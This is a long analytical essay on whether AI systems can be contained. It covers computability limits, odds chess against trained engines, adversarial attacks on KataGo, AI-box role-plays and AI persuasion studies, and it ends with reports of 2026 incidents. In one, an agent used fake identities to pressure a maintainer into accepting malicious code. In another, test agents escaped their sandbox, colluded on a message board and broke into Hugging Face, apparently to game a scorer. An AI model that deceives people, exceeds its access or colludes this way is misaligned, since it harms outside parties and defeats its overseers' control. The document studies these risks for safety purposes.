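The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but leaves open whether someone can show that a particular program is safe. The busy beaver problem, one of the paper's own examples, illustrates the difference. The problem, roughly, is to find how long a program of a given size can run before it stops. No method solves it for every size, and in 2021 the answer was unknown even for tiny machines with five internal states, because researchers had been unable to analyze about 40 of them. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and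 proved that the answer is 47,176,870 steps.

The paper's definition of containment is also unusually demanding. It requires a strategy that stops the machine whenever harm is predictable and "allows it otherwise". A guard who blocks everything that nobody can verify would let no harmful program through, but would fail this test because some of the blocked programs would be harmless. The theorem rules out a guard who never wrongly blocks or wrongly allows a program. An overcautious guard is still possible, and so is one with a small error rate, which Alfonseca and colleagues accept as the best case in practice.

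Many containment measures, like the concrete vault, do not require predictions about the contained program. A proof about the seL4 kernel, for example, holds for any program running on it.

The theorem does pose some problem for guards who want to allow everything harmless. Accidental inputs are rarely the hardest to check, but a hostile system could deliberately write programs that are. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification works only for restricted programs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in that way. This is a good reason to expect containment to make a system much less useful.

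### What intelligence cannot buy

Some goals, such as a forced win at tic-tac-toe, are impossible for any player, however clever. The same is true of a forced win at checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and their program can play well enough to guarantee one.

Prediction has limits too. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only about ten days. A superhuman forecaster would do better than human ones, but it would have to double the accuracy of its measurements for each extra day.

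Defenders can exploit this by acting at random. Suppose a physical source of randomness that an AI system cannot tamper with selects 10% of the system's actions for inspection. The chance that 22 harmful actions all escape inspection is 0.9²², or about 10%, however intelligent the system is. The inspectors also have to recognise a harmful action when they see one, and a single action may be enough to cause a disaster.

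An intelligent opponent can also change the contest. A checkers player who cannot win on the board might bribe the other player, and someone who cannot forecast a storm can still build a shelter. Soviet one-time pads, Enigma and modern processors all failed in ways that calculations of their security did not cover. The appeal to physical limits is right about individual barriers. Where a proof applies and its assumptions hold, the chance of a breach does not rise with the capability gap, and the third step of the original argument is false. But this does not show that a whole system is safe, because finding a way around the barrier may well depend on capability.

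A useful AI system also needs some channel to the outside world, and limiting how much data the channel carries does not control what the data contains. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte parameters and its only connection carries 1,000 characters a second. Copying out the whole model would take about 32 years, and no ingenuity could get more data through, although the model might send a smaller program that did much of the same work. The same connection would carry a page of persuasive text in three seconds, and the text's effect would depend on the person who read it.

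## Chess engines that start with missing pieces

People have measured capability gaps in chess, but nobody has measured those in the security records. The best chess programs have been too strong for any human for about twenty years, but a human can still have a fair chance in an odds game, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. The missing pieces help the human somewhat as walls and alarms help a guard against a prisoner. Odds games therefore roughly measure how large an advantage the weaker side needs to offset a given gap in skill.

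### Ratings and what they leave out

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the log-odds rise linearly with the lead, as in the earlier toy model of breaches. International masters (IMs) are typically rated around 2,400, grandmasters 2,500 or more, and the best humans a little over 2,800. One estimate of the engine Stockfish 14's rating is 3,549, which would give it an expected score of about 0.98 against the world's best player.

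These ratings come from games that start with equal pieces, and they can be a poor guide to odds games, partly because a handicap helps a stronger player more than a weaker one. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident anyway. Similarly, defenders gain less from an advantage in resources if they cannot use it well.

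A rating also measures how well an engine plays against opponents who punish its mistakes. An engine that starts a knight down needs a different skill, which is getting a fallible opponent to make mistakes. Nobody had trained the engines in the early matches to do this.

### Two early wins for material

In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, the reigning computer world champion, which started each game without a knight. The time limit was 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that about 75% of predictions before the match favoured the computer. Smerdon blundered in the opening and lost the first game, then won the other five, trading pieces at the right moments and winning endgames with the extra material. Kaufman, who helped develop Komodo, thought a full knight was too large a handicap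 against a grandmaster at that speed. Picado (2020), in *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match*, quotes a forum discussion from a few days later in which Kaufman wrote that Komodo would need some compensation for the knight to have a decent chance.

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, tested a much larger gap in 2023. titotal's rating was equivalent to about 1,100, roughly 2,450 points below Stockfish 14, so the Elo formula gives an expected score of about one in 1.3 million in an even game. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal lost only one game out of ten. With Stockfish missing two bishops, titotal won about half the games. A missing rook was much less help, because a rook sits in the corner until late in the game, and titotal needed about 50 games to get the first win. With only a knight missing, titotal lost every time.

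By the Elo formula, the missing queen was worth about 2,800 Elo points in those games, with 2,450 cancelling the rating gap and another 380 accounting for titotal winning nine games in ten. titotal tried to avoid large blunders and traded pieces at every opportunity. In the usual count, where a queen is worth 9 points, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Trading off all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and give Stockfish far fewer ways to set traps.

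titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position against a superhuman AI to an amateur's against a grandmaster. titotal's answer was that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, given an extra queen, and that some imbalance of resources is too great for any intelligence to overcome. But titotal conceded that the experiment says very little about how large the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict with a real AI. titotal also noticed that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish when giving odds, because a grandmaster could choose traps that a particular opponent would find difficult. That turned out to be an important weakness in the experiment.

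### Training for the handicap

Stockfish normally looks for the best move against an opponent who replies as well as possible. If it starts without a queen, nearly every move loses against such an opponent. This leaves the search little basis for choosing a move that sets a human a difficult problem over one that leads to an easy loss.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on a neural network. In November 2023 its developers put a version that starts without one of its knights on Lichess, a free chess site. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) explains that they used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine's search assume weaker replies. They set the ratings used in the search to 3,300 for Leela and 2,800 for the human.

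Volunteers then trained networks for odds games. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they trained each network on 100,000 to about 500,000 games. In these games, a Leela network missing a piece typically played against networks trained to imitate humans. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, explained in the same discussion that the two sides never swapped colours. The new network therefore learned strong play for one colour and human play for the other, so its search could look for moves that humans were likely to answer badly.

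In 2024 one of the new Leela networks played 18 knight-odds games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, at the same speed as Smerdon's match. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that it won 14, drew two and lost two. Leela therefore scored five-sixths of the points, the same share Smerdon had scored against Komodo. The difference between the two results is a swing of about 560 Elo points in the engines' favor over four and a half years. The estimate is rough, because the matches were short, Lenderman's was unofficial, and the two grandmasters were not equally strong.

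A further improvement in early 2025 fixed a problem with long searches. Beyond a certain point, the longer Leela searched, the worse it played odds games. The engine explores a tree of possible moves, adding one position at a time. On the opponent's turns, an ordinary search gradually concentrates on the replies that work best for the opponent, so a longer search models a stronger opponent. Eventually the search finds the opponent's answer to every trap, and Leela stops setting traps.

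*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) solved this by freezing the opponent's mix of replies after a small number of visits to a position and then sampling from that mix, so the simulated opponent keeps making plausible mistakes however long the engine searches for its own best move. The table gives the share of queen-odds games Leela won against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
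|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi reports that the change gained the bots about 150 Elo points against humans online.

The specialised bots also avoid simplifying the game, which makes the method that worked for Smerdon and titotal much harder to use. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) suggests that the main goal, whatever the handicap, is to play a reasonable opening and avoid forced exchanges. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives an example of Leela retreating a knight to a worse square to prevent a trade. The bots also choose pawn structures that humans have little experience with. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that an engine giving odds often has to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing more pawns, to create winning chances. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish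 such moves, but humans often fail to.

### Results since 2025

Humans still did well with enough time to think. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight knight-odds games against Leela, with an hour on the clock plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes it as the first such match at classical speed, in which games can last for hours. Benjamin won, but Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, thought the match was close enough that Leela could realistically aim to beat grandmasters under those conditions in the near term.

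Leela was already ahead in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to it 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds.

The best test at classical speed took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results. Nineteen strong players played Leela for prize money at a chess club, where the organisers could rule out computer help. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela started 31 of the 38 games without a rook, and of those it won 18, drew eight and lost five.

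Leela scored 71% at rook odds against opponents with an average rating of 2,166, which corresponds to a performance rating of 2,321. With so few games, anything from about 2,220 to 2,460 is plausible. Many of the opponents were teenagers whose ratings may have lagged behind their ability, in which case 2,321 is a little too low. In 17 games against titled players, Leela won nine, drew five and lost three.

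Leela usually won through complicated tactics, after the human had overlooked something or run short of time. The five human wins came from simplifying into winning endgames. No human won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, while some lost with 90–92%. The link between accuracy and winning is partly circular, because Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces a player's winning chances. Someone who starts far ahead and stays there will therefore score highly almost by definition.

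Leela also started without a rook in 59 blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, most of them at three minutes plus two seconds a move. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2,909. That is about 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both cases, so the difference comes mainly from how long the humans had to think.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against a Leela bot that started without its queen, while the player started without a knight. After 300 games at three minutes a side, the bot had scored over 86% against strong opponents, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating over 2,700, then won the prize 20–14 after a losing record on the first day. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026),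 the bot performed more than 100 points worse with the extra second, though the players had also gained experience by then. In a second challenge, Leela played without either knight, and the time limit returned to three minutes a side with no added time.

| Human side | Engine's handicap | Human's time | Engine's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smerdon, 2020 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 1 of 6 (17%) |
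| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 of 59 (75%) |
| Jerusalem players, 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Xiong, 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14 of 34 (41%) |

Some chess programmers doubt that the blitz results mean much. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that anyone can make simple oversights at such speeds and asked for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that few titled players would play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He expected the bots to perform several hundred rating points worse at long time limits.

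The bots had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025, but those games are a biased sample. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of results by handicap and rating, suggests that people stop playing or choose a smaller handicap once they are winning consistently, whereas those who keep losing carry on. People may also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. In one group of players with similar ratings, a single user had played more than a thousand games. These biases probably make Leela look stronger than it is, so the prize matches and the Jerusalem event are better evidence.

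### How large a handicap is enough

Before engines were trained to play with missing pieces, people greatly underestimated how large a handicap a human would need to be safe from losing. In 2020, a knight seemed too large a handicap for an engine to beat a grandmaster in a 15-minute game, but by 2024 engines could win at knight odds. titotal, rated about 1,100, easily beat Stockfish with an extra queen. By December 2025, according to Leela's developers, a human needed to be close to international master strength to break even at queen odds in blitz. The faster games explain part of that difference of about 1,300 rating points, but much of it presumably comes from the training.

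Most of the improvement came from modelling human weaknesses rather than from playing objectively better moves. Similarly, a security barrier may stop a very capable attacker who has never prepared for it, but fail against one who is no more capable in general but has practised. Tests with unspecialised attackers can therefore make a defence look much safer than it is.

titotal's broader conclusion survives, though, because a large enough handicap still wins. One reader of the Lichess analysis, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, had lost several times at queen odds and given up. Against Leela without both bishops and both knights, the same person won after about nine games. Leela had only its queen, its rooks and its pawns left, and once the reader had traded some of those, there were few enough possible moves to check each one for danger. Trading pieces works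 a little like Lockdown Mode on an iPhone, in that it removes options the stronger side could have exploited.

More time helps the weaker side for a similar reason, since it lets that side check more of the remaining options. Kaufman, then 78, wrote in 2025 that he generally lost to the queen-odds bot at blitz but generally won with more time. Defenders who can force a faster opponent to wait may gain a great deal, though an AI attacking software would try to avoid waiting.

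Leela's developers estimated in 2024 that each extra point of missing material lowers Leela's performance by about 70 Elo. At that rate, a human rated 400 Elo lower would need nearly six more points of material, about two knights, to get the same score. The break-even ratings estimated after Jerusalem, about 2,400 for a rook and 2,600 for a knight, imply a steeper rate of about 125 Elo per point of material. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found in tests with language models that weaker overseers generally became less likely to succeed as the capability gap grew, at a rate that varied widely between tasks.

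A guard needs to do much better than break even, and even titotal's nine wins in ten would mean a breach in one attempt out of ten. By the Elo formula, raising an expected score from 90% to 99.9% takes another 820 rating points. At 70 Elo points per point of material, that is about 12 points of material, or a queen and a knight on top of the handicap that gave nine wins in ten. Nobody has tested whether the formula holds for gaps this large. The calculation also ignores draws, which would count as successes for a guard who only has to prevent an escape.

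### Holes in superhuman play

A weaker player can sometimes beat a superhuman one without any handicap. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo, with about 14% of the computing power that KataGo's own training took. The attacking program practised against a copy of KataGo that had stopped learning, and it could query the copy's network about any position.

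A program trained to attack the Go program KataGo won 97% of 1,000 games against it at a strongly superhuman setting. The attacking program still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware. Yet even amateurs beat the attacking program. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only a move before the capture.

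One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Elo ratings cannot describe these results, because the attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacking program.

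Humans can quickly teach beginners to avoid the trick. KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training in December 2022, and the original attacking program almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions. An attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The second defence put KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against an updated attacker. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, then won 81% of games when the program searched fewer positions per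 move. The third was a Go program built around a different type of neural network, which also lost to ring attacks. *ResTNet* (2024) reports more success with a network that combines two types, which substantially reduced one attacker's average success rate from its original level of about 70%. But the KataGo results suggest that stopping a known attacker is much easier than stopping a new one.

These results give a weaker defender some hope of finding an exploitable flaw in a stronger AI. Wang and colleagues found one by training against a copy of the system for more than 2,000 GPU-days, but a defender facing an unfamiliar system might not have a copy or that much computing power. The results are more worrying for plans to use AI systems as defenders, because a superhuman defender could have a flaw that a much weaker system can exploit.

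### Where the analogy breaks down

Chess and Go have fixed rules, and both players see the whole board and know every legal move in advance. An engine can surprise a human with the purpose of a move, but it cannot invent a new kind of piece. titotal accepted that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. A chess player also knows that the game has started. One reader replied to titotal that a hostile AI would hide the conflict from humans until it was sure of winning.

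Some differences favour the defenders. A chess player must move every turn and cannot remove more of the engine's pieces mid-game, whereas guards can cut off a system's access or shut it down if they notice a problem in time. An AI system is also unlikely to get as much practice against its guards as Leela's networks had against imitation humans, unless its developers train it, perhaps unintentionally, in environments that resemble the one meant to contain it.

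## Persuading the guard: AI-box role-plays and persuasion experiments

Nearly every secure place has someone who can open it. A prison officer has keys, and the people who run a confined AI could connect it to the internet. Few prison staff are known to have helped with escapes, but most prisoners have little to offer them. An AI that argues better than any human might not need a bribe. People have tested this with role-plays between humans and, more recently, with experiments on AI models.

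### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Yudkowsky began offering a bet to people who said that an AI sealed in a computer could never talk them into releasing it. Yudkowsky would play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, and the other person would play the gatekeeper, the only one who could let it out. If the gatekeeper kept the AI in, Yudkowsky would pay $10. Nathan Russell played in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, when the stake was $20, and both let the AI out.

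Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The AI's player may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, even by dropping out of character, but must keep talking until time is up and may not consult friends. Neither player may reveal what happened unless both agree.

People later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he won. He played three more games at higher stakes, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped.

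Gatekeepers seem to have won most of the games other people have played. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage had lost an earlier game in 2013 and lost two more that September, and described AI victories as the exception. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports another AI win. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI's player lost, and the gatekeeper found the game dull.

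These games show that one human, using only text, can sometimes talk another into something the other had firmly resolved not to do. They don't give a usable success rate, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He won three of his five games, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample. They were volunteers, and some had offered money to play. Because of the secrecy, nobody can check whether those who gave in did so for reasons that would also move someone guarding a real AI.

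Both players were human, so the games are another record of roughly matched opponents. A more capable persuader should do at least as well under the same conditions, but a real guard would face different ones. Gatekeepers in the game know that there is no AI and that letting it out will hurt nobody. On the other hand, a real AI could offer real rewards, or get out by persuading someone to run a program they don't realise is harmful.

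SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage, no longer endorsed the decision to release the AI after thinking it over. A mandatory waiting period before release might have changed the result of that game.

### AI models against human persuaders

In Salvi and Gallotti's *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and education. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. It also raised the odds of a participant moving towards the opponent's view by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). A preprint of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports an increase of only 21% when GPT-4 lacked the details, and that increase could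 easily have been chance.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on quiz questions with known answers. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took the quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers and human persuaders could earn money by doing well.

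People working alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did, a drop about twice as large. Claude's lead over human persuaders in getting people to choose its answer shrank from about 13 percentage points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. People who confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments followed its advice less often afterwards, but they did not become warier of human persuaders in the same way. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over humans, although it was better at misleading people.

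Other early results were mixed too. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel's *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled existing comparisons and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

The best evidence now favours AI over human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted participants' ratings, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

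| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 13 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | – | about 10 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their own chats. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI average.

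AI is therefore already outside the human range in this contest. Its 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters is larger than their lead over random members of the public. Yet the models came nowhere near total control over the people they talked to. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. The AI's odds of winning over an opponent of the policy were about two to three times a human's. If that ratio held for a guard whom a skilled human could persuade one time in a hundred, the AI would succeed two or three times in a hundred. Nobody has tested whether it holds, and a much more capable system might do far better.

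There is also some evidence that larger models are more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, without a human persuader for comparison. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion. Specialised methods could add more. A small open-source model became about as persuasive as an ordinary version of GPT-4o when a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, chose the best of the small model's draft replies. As in odds chess, a system's general strength can be a poor guide to how well it does once someone has prepared it for a particular contest.

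### Changing a mind and opening a door

A guard who moves from 5 to 18 on a 100-point scale of willingness to release an AI would still refuse. The participants in these experiments had no duty to resist, and they risked nothing by changing their minds, except for the quiz takers, who risked a small reward. Real guards know the rule, may expect someone to try to talk them out of it, and could lose their jobs or go to prison for breaking it. None of these experiments measured persuasion against that kind of resistance. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also notes that earlier research mostly concerns public policy and uses American and British participants.

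Two sets of experiments came closer to the guard's situation by measuring actions. In the last of the 2026 experiments comparing AI with experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

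The models and strategies that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, so experiments on opinions may be a poor guide to what a guard would do. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that the guard most likely to be persuaded may be one who already thinks the AI should be free.

### A refusal in July 2026

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was running a hacking exercise when an agent powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

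The maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, who had spotted the code and posted a warning (Reuters, 2026). The agent replied that the code was harmless, and a second account, also run by the agent, agreed. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicions, and he stood by the warning. The maintainer then rejected the code "for security reasons".

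Demir could check the code independently and get a second opinion. In the AI-box game, the AI's player decides the result of any test of the AI, the gatekeeper may not ask friends, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the story just skips ahead a week. Demir's refusal suggests that a guard who can check independently and consult others is harder to fool than the role-plays imply. But one failed attempt is very little evidence about the success rate. By the rule for records without breaches, it shows only that the rate is probably below 95%. AISI wrote that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

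A slower campaign against another open-source project, apparently by humans, did succeed. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems, while other accounts pressed the maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in early 2024, added a back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March after noticing logins were taking about half a second too long.

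Refusing can also have personal consequences. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's submission, and that the agent then allegedly published a disparaging post about him. Shambaugh refused because the project was not accepting such submissions from AI.

### Remedies and their costs

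One remedy is to require several guards to agree before approving a request. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants people might test. Like layered barriers, extra guards help most if they fail independently, but the same argument may well work on all of them. Guards with different backgrounds, some of whom never talk to the AI, should be less likely to fail together. More guards also block more harmless requests. If each guard wrongly refuses one harmless request in ten, three independent guards will block 27%.

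A stricter remedy is to let the AI answer only narrow questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry 20 bits, about as much information as four random letters and too little for a persuasive speech. But a single false answer can still do harm if the question is whether a design is safe to build. Bostrom suggested asking several slightly different systems and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. An AI restricted to narrow answers would be much less useful, since it couldn't write a program or explain a diagnosis. Mathematics is a partial exception, because software can check a long proof and show people only whether it is valid.

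Developers could also forbid conversation and let people read only finished messages. In the 2025 experiments on British participants, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so banning conversation would remove only about a third of the effect.

Slowing the AI down had a similar effect. In the contest with the debaters, the AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. When it was limited to about 55 words every 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters, who were the best humans in that experiment. A more capable system, however, might use the wait to plan. At that speed, a 3,000-word report would take more than 80 minutes, which may be acceptable for an adviser but not for an agent that writes software.

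A delay between the conversation and the decision would give guards time to check what they had heard, and some of the persuasion would wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But in the 2025 experiments, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so an overnight delay would probably help mainly by giving guards time to ask other people.

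Replacing guards often would give an AI less time to win anyone's trust. But new guards would not have learned to distrust it, as the quiz takers did, unless they read their predecessors' records. Hiding the guards' identities might also help, given GPT-4's success at persuading people whose personal details it had, but in the 2025 experiments personalisation added less than half a point on average.

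A fixed rule like Matplotlib's leaves the guard fewer decisions for an AI to try to sway, but it will reject some harmless and useful work. Someone must also be able to change the rule, so an AI could try to persuade that person instead.

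## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic without needing to persuade anyone to release them. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. These incidents are the first record of attempts to contain an AI, so they bear on the original argument more directly than the records of prisons or ciphers do.

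### OpenAI, May to July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment with no direct internet access, but all the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and did not intend to release, caused most of the trouble. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

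| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; at about the same time, an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the shared service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
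| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the service; staff discover the takeover and disconnect it |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume after fixes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems |
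| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and stops the evaluation |

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before the break-in, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but they responded forcefully only after the crash. On 5 and 6 July they cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had found and reported the flaw to the service's maker. The people in charge of incident response still did not realise that agents had been passing one another messages, or why that mattered. The agents' first few attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, but within about a day of the restart they had found another flaw that the defenders did not know about.

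Inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face while investigating an alert about a separate attack on its own systems, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway, because its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. By the time OpenAI made the discovery, 55 days had passed since the agents first reached the internet. That is about four times Mandiant's median detection time for ordinary intrusions in 2025, even though the agents were working on computers that OpenAI owned and could switch off.

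OpenAI now runs a monitor that reads what its models write while reasoning. The company believes the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents were quite open in their written reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so its estimate benefits from hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

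### The agents that joined in

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the other works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were probably between 1% and 4% of the total.

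The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had tasks that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks fit that description, and they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to find the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

Hundreds of agents broke into another company, and Wijk and colleagues think they did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings that counted as answers. They held back because they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained each answer in the intended way, and they wanted to get around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built it.

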